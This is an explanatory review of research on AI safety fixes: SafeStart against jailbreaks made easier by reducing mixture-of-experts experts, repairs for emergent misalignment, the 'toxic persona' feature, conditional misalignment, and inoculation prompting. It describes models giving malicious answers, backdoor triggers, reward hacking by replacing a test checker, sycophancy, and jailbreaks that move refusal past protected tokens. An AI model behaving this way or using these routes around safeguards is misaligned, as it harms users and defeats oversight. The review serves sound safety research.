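The table gives the main results, with attack success measured under refusal suppression and speedup when generating text for eight requests at a time.

| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per token, before and after the cut | 4 → 3 | 6 → 4 | 8 → 6 |
| Attack success, original | 46.6% | 43.6% | 24.2% |
| Attack success, fewer experts | 65.0% | 50.2% | 33.7% |
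| Attack success, SafeStart | 46.0% | 44.3% | 25.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, original | 24.0% | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, fewer experts | 18.8% | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, SafeStart | 24.0% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Speedup, fewer experts | 15.8% | 27.4% | 16.0% |
| Speedup, SafeStart | 15.9% | 23.4% | 15.0% |

SafeStart brought attack success back to within 1.3 points of the original and kept at least 85% of the speedup. It also restored the original rates of refusing harmless requests, including Qwen1.5-MoE's rather high 24%. SafeStart aims to recover the original model's behaviour, so it can't correct weaknesses that were there before the cut. Nearly half of the jailbreaks still worked on two of the three models.

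The held-out test is strong because Potraghloo and colleagues fixed the settings and analysis before generating any replies to its 889 new requests. Using fewer experts raised attack success by 21.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 5.8 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10.3 in OLMoE. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 2.6 and 0.8 points, respectively. DeepSeek-V2-Lite still failed the planned test, which required evidence that any remaining rise was below 3 points.

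SafeStart can also make a larger cut in the number of experts usable. With about half the usual experts, the three models ran 38% to 44% faster than the originals, and attack success on the main prompts rose by at most 0.6 points, compared with 13 to 36 points without the repair. On the held-out requests, the increase was up to 3.9 points. The larger cut still lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, because most of the reasoning comes after the eighth token.

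The repair loses the time saved while processing the prompt, which was 3% to 6% of the wait for the first token. It also saves no time on replies of eight tokens or fewer, so a service that mostly returns one-word labels would gain no speed. In a simulation of requests arriving at random, SafeStart kept only 60% to 65% of the gain in time per token on Qwen1.5-MoE. Part of the difference arose because the unrepaired model wrote shorter answers, which freed the processor sooner.

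### Attacks that act after the opening

SafeStart protects only the first eight tokens, so it can fail when a jailbreak moves the decision to refuse further into the reply. Under prefix injection, cutting experts raised attack success on Ling-lite by 6.8 points without SafeStart and by 12.5 points with it. Protecting 32 tokens reduced the rise to 1.5 points, so a longer protected opening would be safer against such prompts, but it keeps only 77% to 82% of the speedup on the three main models.

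Potraghloo and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, who could target the unprotected part of the reply. They also report no SafeStart results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The repair probably would not make the two-expert version of that model usable, since the model would still generate almost all of a long answer with two experts.

### Other ways of saving computation

Similar losses occur with other serving methods. As a model writes, it stores numbers from earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and operators often store these numbers less precisely to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals with 4-bit storage, while perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at the same precision, but Gemma-2-9B remained safe even at 3 bits. A procedure that takes about 35 GPU-minutes identifies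 where a model needs more precise storage, and using it recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them all at once, which saves time. Strict checking preserves the larger model's behaviour, but some operators relax it to gain speed. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that relaxed checking reduced resistance to jailbreaks much more than mathematical ability. Their repair checks the early tokens more strictly and keeps 99.8% of the speedup. This result, from a different way of saving time, supports SafeStart's focus on the opening.

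The effect on safety is hard to predict from the type of saving. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that storing weights in 4 bits made models comply with requests they had previously refused. But in Potraghloo and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE was 8.5 points safer under refusal suppression, although it lost more accuracy than the version with three experts.

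### Testing the deployed version or undoing the change

All these weaknesses come from deployment choices, so a benchmark run on the original model can't detect them. Two companies can offer the same open-weight model under the same name but use different numbers of experts, and their users may have no way to tell. Operators therefore need to run safety tests, including jailbreaks, on the exact configuration they serve. Testing models of this size takes little compute, and one set of 1,416 test requests took minutes on a single graphics card.

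An operator who finds a loss of safety can also return to the original number of experts, an option that doesn't exist when the weakness comes from training. This restores the original behaviour with no new code, and the only drawback is slower generation. For the three affected models, using fewer experts saved about 14% to 22% of generation time with eight requests at once but less than 4% with 128, because a large batch uses almost every expert anyway. Restoring the original number is therefore usually better for a busy service, while SafeStart makes more sense for an operator who handles only a few requests at a time.

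## Re-aligning a misaligned model with about a hundred examples

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe, sometimes in ways unrelated to the topic of the training data. A developer who kept the earlier weights can go back to them, but the model then loses everything it learned from the training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that needs little data. The OpenAI team took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code brought it almost back to normal on their main test. Later experiments showed that a repaired model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

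### How narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

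The apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter more than the code. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not cause misalignment. When the user had requested insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, training on it did not cause misalignment on standard questions.

Wang and colleagues found the same effect with wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

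Vulnerability depends on both the model and the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the cases were concentrated among the largest. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 4% of general questions after training on insecure code, but to 20–26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

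Benchmarks of harmful requests can miss emergent misalignment because it mainly affects answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of it on one such benchmark, StrongREJECT. Wang and colleagues instead used 44 open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Their misalignment score is the percentage of answers that another model judged to show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts.

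### Repairing GPT-4o with secure code or health advice

Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it further on good examples, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, or about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, due to a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports a score of 0% after 30 steps. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the score to 0.5% after 35 steps.

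The repair was less complete on other measures. Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of bad behaviours during the secure-code repair. All of them became less common, but some had not returned to baseline after 180 steps, or about 720 examples. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Health advice seems to have stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other topics without fully removing the original tendency. A developer who knows which subject caused the problem should use good examples from that subject.

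Some independent evidence suggests that re-alignment works. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with narrow training, then trained them on answers from a well-behaved model. Three training methods all brought them close to their original behaviour. Training on answers from a misaligned model transferred only part of its misbehaviour. The difference is possibly because Llama and OLMo had both been through extensive safety training, which may make good behaviour easier to restore.

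Rao and colleagues give a reason for caution about quick repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Forty good examples appeared to repair the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that the difference in length also explained most of the repair's apparent speed.

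The GPT-4o repair may still have been real. GPT-4o generated both the secure and the insecure code for that work, which should make the two sets more alike, though their lengths are worth checking. But a repaired model may well become misaligned again if the developer later trains it on more bad data, so the source of that data needs fixing too.

Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data can also make a model's existing misbehaviour more common. Wang and colleagues saw this with some datasets when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and started with a misalignment score of 7%. Developers should therefore measure misalignment after any further training, even when they trust the examples.

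### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The autoencoder for GPT-4o had about 2.1 million features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that activate it most strongly.

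The search had three steps:

1. Run the original and misaligned models on the same questions and rank the features by how much their activation increased.
2. Take the top 1,000 and add each one to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misbehaviour.
3. Subtract the most promising ones from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the misbehaviour stops.

The feature that stood out was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better.

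This suggests how narrow training can have such broad effects. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so the training algorithm can easily fit the bad examples by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits. In support of this explanation, adding the feature to the original model made every set of wrong advice more probable and almost all the sets of correct advice less probable.

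The same toxic persona feature gave an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, always 6,000 in total. The misalignment score stayed at zero until a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad, but the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% was bad. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment but was more deceptive in separate tests.

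A developer can use this warning only with access to the model's activations and a suitable autoencoder. The test was fairly easy because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the questions that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature still ranked 58th. An auditor who examined the top hundred features would have found it but would still have had to recognise its importance.

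### Restoring the helpful assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features that became less active after training on bad advice. Many were associated with explanations, advice and answers to questions. The feature that weakened most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", was normally active at the start of each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of answers were incoherent.

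Many of these features could repair a misaligned model, but removing them from a healthy one had little effect. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the toxic features cause the misbehaviour and the helpful ones protect against it. Developers could use these features as another fix, which needs no new examples but requires modified software on every request. The published tests don't show whether this fix affects the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

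### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

All these repairs were judged mainly on general questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions that contain reminders of the bad training data. They found misalignment that standard tests miss because it appears only when such reminders are present.

In their clearest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary recipes for dishes without fish, mixed with fish and seafood recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and zero for the same question without the maritime setting. The model had apparently learned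 to give misaligned answers when the subject was fish or the sea, even when the user didn't ask for a recipe.

GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern less clearly. With only 10% poisonous recipes, it already gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so a standard test was more likely to catch the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues then returned to insecure code, mixing it with ordinary chat examples for which GPT-4.1 had written helpful and harmless replies. In a separate experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 of the chat examples. They asked the models eight general questions, each both with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

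| Model | Training data | Standard questions | Code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, mixed with chat | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

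Mixing in good data almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions but reduced them much less on the code-like ones. In GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers to code-like questions by less than three percentage points. Other reminders of code, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised misalignment. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice.

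The results for later fine-tuning are much less alarming. With eight questions, 100 answers to each, and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues call the misalignment substantial on two of the questions, but even if all ten answers came from those two, their average rate would be under 2%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format, so the repair was incomplete, but it removed nearly all of the misalignment.

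More misalignment may remain after re-alignment if it arose from realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic research on models that learned to cheat during training and then went through safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the models as agents.

### Why good data can leave the problem in place

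Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only in contexts that resemble those examples. Good data from a different context discourages the general change but does little to improve behaviour in the bad context. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* examines whether misbehaviour can be confined to certain contexts without good data, using three families of models trained only on harmful examples that contain a trigger. It presents this confinement as a basic property of emergent misalignment.

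This may explain an apparent conflict between the two main studies. When Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, misalignment showed up on standard questions once 75% of the code was insecure. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with chat, even 90% insecure code caused almost no misalignment on standard questions. In the chat mixture, the model could use the presence of code to identify which requests should get insecure answers, while the all-code mixture had no obvious cue. The studies used different graders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

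If this explanation is right, secure code should repair a model trained on insecure code better than general chat does, because secure code shows good behaviour in the same context. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that secure code did more to stop insecure code than health advice did. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test the prediction, because they repaired their models only with chat data.

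The toxic persona feature's warning at 5% bad data may also have been more accurate than it first seemed. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 5% insecure code looked safe on standard questions but gave some misaligned answers in the code-like format. The feature might therefore help detect conditional misalignment, although the two studies used different mixtures and neither tested this directly.

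### How much the fixes still help

A developer could argue that these fixes are still worthwhile because they reduce total misbehaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues agree. Their results allow a rough estimate of the reduction. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of standard questions and 65% of questions that resembled the code data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, the rates were at most 0.4% and 22.3%.

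If 5% of a service's requests resembled the bad data, mixing would cut the overall rate of bad answers from about 22% to 1.5%. If 90% did, as might happen with a coding assistant, the rate would fall only from about 61% to 20%. These figures are much higher than the rates to expect in real use, because the test questions are meant to draw out bad answers. The code-like prompts may also have differed between the two cases. But the comparison shows that mixing helps least when people use the model for the task it was fine-tuned on, and developers usually fine-tune a model for that use.

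The reply is therefore right about the rate of misbehaviour, but the fixes make the remaining problem harder to find. A model that gives malicious answers to a fifth of ordinary questions will fail almost any safety test, and its developer will probably never release it, but one that gives them only in a code-like format may pass and reach users. This matters most for agents, which often work with code and can act on a malicious answer.

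A developer who has the training data can reduce this risk by testing the model with standard safety questions put into the format of each dataset, for example by asking for answers as code, recipes or legal letters. This takes little effort compared with training and doesn't require knowing which dataset is bad. The tests may still miss some cases. In experiments with inoculation prompting, a fix that adds an instruction during training, the misbehaviour was sometimes set off even by prompts that meant the opposite of that instruction.

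### Safeguards during fine-tuning

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models often can't inspect every example, so it may prefer to prevent misalignment during training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of safeguard in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. One was inoculation prompting. The others work as follows:

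- A KL penalty discourages the model from changing the probabilities it gives to each token.
- LDIFS discourages changes in its activations instead.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the direction already makes bad answers more probable, the weights have less need to change in that way.
- Interleaving mixes in general examples of good behaviour, here equal to 5% of the training data.

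Kaczér and colleagues improved on interleaving by choosing examples that a misaligned model finds much less probable than an aligned one does. They scored each example as

score = (L(misaligned) − L(aligned)) / (L(aligned) + ε)

where L is the average prediction error per token and ε is a small constant that prevents extreme scores. If the errors are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The examples with the highest scores should work hardest against misalignment. Many of these were refusals, which made the trained model's answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

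The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on four bad datasets, covering code, law, medicine and security. The last column gives the share of misaligned answers to new questions on the same topic as the training data.

| Safeguard | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
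| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

LDIFS had no effect, while the other four safeguards in the table removed most of the general misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected examples because the KL penalty and preventive steering can interfere with learning. With the KL penalty, the model failed to learn arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings, scoring at most 1% on the altered problems, compared with 30% to 38% without it. Preventive steering didn't prevent the model from learning this arithmetic, but it did interfere with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. A smaller model trained this way with preventive steering scored 38% on maths problems, compared with 91% after normal training and 66% before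 training.

These failures may be less common in practice. The swapped symbols were a deliberately extreme test. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, both safeguards did slightly better than normal training. Each result in the table comes from a single training run, so the small difference between preventive steering and the selected examples could be due to chance.

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the last column as a success, because a provider may want customers to be able to teach a model unusual behaviour without changing it more broadly. But if the bad data was included by accident, a high figure is a failure. With the selected examples, the model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of new medical questions after training on bad medical advice. A hospital that had trained on faulty records would find the KL penalty more useful, although 36% of the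 answers would still be misaligned.

Choosing the examples requires running several misaligned models and one aligned model over the candidate data once. The provider can then reuse the selection for every customer, and the extra 5% of data adds about 5% to the cost of training. The method worked on insecure code even when the misaligned models used for selection had learned only from bad medical, legal and security advice. This matters because a provider can't know what kind of bad data a customer will upload.

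However, the method is a form of data mixing, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that it could hide misalignment in the same way as their own mixtures. Their results don't cover the KL penalty or preventive steering. It would be useful to test all of these safeguards with general questions that resemble the training data.

Stopping training earlier is an even simpler safeguard. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. One model trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but the version saved at step 8 had learned the task and still behaved well on unrelated questions. When no saved version had fully learned the task without becoming misaligned, stopping after 75% to 87% of the progress on the task still produced an aligned model. Stopping early needs no extra data, but the developer has to save versions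 during training and test each one.

When a developer finds misalignment only after training, retraining the original model without the bad examples is safer than repairing the misaligned one, provided the examples are easy to identify and the original weights are available. For a few thousand examples, retraining is usually affordable. Re-alignment makes more sense when the earlier training was expensive or the bad data is hard to find. It costs little enough that a developer can use many more than 120 examples, drawn from every subject in the training data.

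## A one-line instruction during training that limits what a model learns from bad data

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts in the training data, whereas most of the safeguards described so far add good examples or restrict how far training can change the model. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains as usual, and then runs the finished model without the instruction. The method is meant for data that teaches both something useful and something harmful. For example, a set of programming answers may teach good Python but also show how to cheat on tests, and deleting the answers would remove the good Python along with the cheating.

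### How asking for a behaviour can stop a model from learning it

The clearest demonstration comes from an experiment unrelated to safety in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The team rewrote the correct answers to short maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers used both Spanish and capitals, even in ordinary conversation. The team then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" on every example. When tested without that prompt, the new model almost never spoke Spanish but still often wrote in capitals, even though none of its training examples contained English in capitals.

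The proposed explanation is that training changes a model less when the model was already likely to produce the examples. If the model makes a choice with probability p, a training step on that choice pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose that language is a single choice and that the model would answer an English question in Spanish 1% of the time. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them.

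Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what a model associated with a system prompt. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still answered in Spanish with the Bob prompt. When they skipped the first stage, so that the name Alice had no link to a language, the model answered in German with the Bob prompt too. This is good evidence that the prompt works through what the model already associates with it. A similar test with capital letters in place of German showed a weaker effect.

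The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt at test time. In a repeat of the Spanish experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the inoculated model gave 75% of its answers in English capitals when the system prompt asked for concise replies, compared with 2% without inoculation. When the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the figures were 35% with inoculation and 1% without.

### Results on harmful behaviour

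Tan and colleagues next tried the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 models trained on examples of insecure code, cheating at simple tasks, or odd tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code, because the instruction targeted malice in general. Their scores on two knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU, did not differ significantly from those of models trained without the instruction.

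The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The training data contained 6,000 insecure programs, each requested with a secret marker, and 6,000 secure ones requested without it. An instruction describing an evil assistant activated by "an unusual token" made the marker largely ineffective without naming it. A developer could therefore use such an instruction without knowing which examples an attacker had planted.

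Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same idea in a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, and looked more closely at useful skills. They tested four combinations of a skill and an unwanted behaviour.

| Model | Skill | Unwanted behaviour | What the instruction told the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | Solving Python problems | Writing code that passes only the visible test | To pass only that test | Less cheating, more correct solutions |
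| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring restaurant reviews | Giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance | That such reviews score higher | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | To behave as if the user is right | Less agreement, usually a small loss of skill |
| Qwen2-7B base | Writing persuasive replies | Abuse | To write a very mean reply | Less abuse, slightly more persuasive |

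Every training example in the coding test showed cheating, but with two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned to follow requests and write valid code. That benefit would probably be smaller for a model that already did both well. In all four tests, inoculation generally did better than adding a safety instruction only after training, when the model was in use.

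### Why it is hard to choose the instruction

The explanation above suggests a way to choose an instruction before training, which is to give each candidate to the model and keep the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In the four cases where Wichers and colleagues could test this, the correlation between how often an instruction produced bad behaviour and how well it later worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method is useful for discarding poor candidates but doesn't reliably identify the best one. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but much less well when "Behave" was replaced with "Respond".

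The selection method fails if the model ignores the instruction before training. None of the candidate instructions made the Qwen2 base model cheat, yet several still worked during training. Safety training can cause the same problem, because a model may refuse to play an evil assistant. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to prevent emergent misalignment often failed to produce it before training. The researchers wrote ten rephrasings and kept one about a "villainous and wicked advisor".

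The meaning of the instruction also doesn't easily explain one of Tan and colleagues' results. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Telling the model during training that it loved owls prevented the rise, and so did telling it that it hated them, but telling it that it loved birds did not.

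Wichers and colleagues list several other weaknesses. The developer has to know in advance what the unwanted behaviour is. Training for more epochs (passes through the data) sometimes reduced the benefit, perhaps because long training overrode the model's initial interpretation of the instruction. In two of six models, inoculation also made the finished model more likely to misbehave when asked to. One of those two also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests, so a developer may need to add examples of refusals or do the safety training afterwards.

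The effect of inoculation also depends on whether training counts prediction errors on the model's replies alone or on the prompts as well. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that counting both made inoculation suppress other traits in the data more strongly. This helps if those traits are also harmful, but is a drawback if one of them is the skill the developer wants.

### Compared with penalties for cheating

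Those experiments used fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it can discover a way to cheat that no example contains. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared several fixes in this setting. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and left a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its answers. Without a fix, the trained model cheated on 79% of test problems.

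The main alternative to inoculation was to penalize cheating. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, the software subtracted as much reward as a correct answer earned. With a perfect monitor, cheating fell to about zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. A perfect monitor is rarely available, but a probe on the model's activations also brought cheating to zero, even though it classified only 80% of attempts correctly. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, made by deliberately adding errors to the perfect one, cheating averaged 15% because one of the three training runs failed.

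Inoculation gave only modest protection. Models seldom cheated after some runs but learned the trick almost completely in others, and the most protective instruction also reduced programming performance the most. With three runs per method, small differences mean little, but a developer who can detect the cheating is clearly better off using a penalty here. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, extends the comparison to medical conversations in which flattery earns part of the reward. Its best fixes matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase cheating. It also stresses how much results varied between runs and how much imperfect monitors limit the penalties.

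Inoculation did much better in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The task was to combine numbers to reach a target, and the added text described how to disable the checker. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly every attempt during training but hardly ever once the researchers removed that text. The reason for the difference is unclear because the task, the models and the wording all changed.

The method may also be better at keeping cheating from leading to other misbehaviour than at preventing the cheating itself. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which inoculation during reinforcement learning cut emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour beyond the cheating, by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

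### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The main objection is that inoculation can leave conditional misalignment, in which the model misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced misaligned answers. The rate reached 31% across the prompts they tried. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. This matters because many deployers' system prompts contain similar phrases.

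A second experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of replies. One showed no benefit, and the researchers left it out of the later tests. When the test prompts included the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

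Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but produced the persona in up to 90% of replies from others. A different training instruction, about a well-known twentieth-century person, worked in every run, and only very similar prompts reversed its effect. The choice of training instruction therefore affects both what disappears from ordinary tests and what other prompts can still bring out.

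*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brought back more of the behaviour when its activations were more like those of the training prompts. Similarity of activations predicted the outcome better than similarity of wording or meaning. A developer with the weights could use activation similarity to decide which of a thousand system prompts to test first. The evidence covers only two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5, and it doesn't show that the similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

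Two features of realistic training seem to reduce the problem, the first being data that the model wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer incorrectly. With that instruction present, 11.6% of the trained model's replies to general questions were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, compared with 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, prompts similar in form to the instruction or opposite in meaning had no effect. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

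The second is reasoning in the training examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the training instruction present was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with their full reasoning. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from those examples, leaving only the answers and the empty reasoning markers, the rate was 6.3%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the reasoning text, possibly the markers or differences in the answers.

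### Whether the change of prompt explains the results

An inoculated model is trained with one prompt and tested with another. Riché and nielsrolf (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this change accounts for part of the apparent benefit. A model can learn to associate everything in the training data with any fixed phrase that accompanies it, whatever the phrase means. Removing the phrase then weakens all the learned behaviour, including the useful part.

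They checked this by repeating seven published set-ups with the instruction replaced by irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that Venus spins clockwise. In five of the seven, at least one irrelevant sentence noticeably weakened some of what the model had learned. Switching from one neutral system prompt to another between training and testing also reduced emergent misalignment in several cases.

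The researchers also replaced the single instruction with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model had no fixed phrase to rely on. This often restored the wanted behaviour, but usually some of the unwanted behaviour too. In the insecure-code test, rephrasing undid the entire reduction in emergent misalignment.

A separate problem arises when the instruction asks for exactly what the data shows, because the examples then contain almost nothing surprising and the model learns very little of any kind. Someone who measured only the bad behaviour would mistake this for success.

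These results suggest that the benefit is smaller than it seemed, but they don't account for all of it. Riché and nielsrolf used small models, with one training run for each data point, and they accept that inoculation affects unwanted traits more strongly when it works well. In the Spanish test, irrelevant sentences strengthened both traits. Wichers and colleagues had also tried unrelated instructions, such as telling the model not to write C#, and these did much worse than requests to cheat. The meaning of the instruction clearly matters, but measuring how much requires a control model trained with an irrelevant sentence.

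### Attempts to close the gap

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mix of neutral prompts, unrelated prompts, and prompts that contradict the instruction. This should teach the model not to produce the bad behaviour when a prompt merely resembles the instruction or asks for the opposite. The method addresses the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found, but the developer has to know which examples are clean.

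Another approach is to replace the English instruction with something users can't type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) keep the rest of the model fixed while training a new token to stand for the behaviour. They then use the token during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment. This outperformed other forms of inoculation and worked against cheating for reward, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour behind inputs users can't reach rather than deleting it. On an open-weight model, someone who can insert arbitrary embeddings might still reach it.

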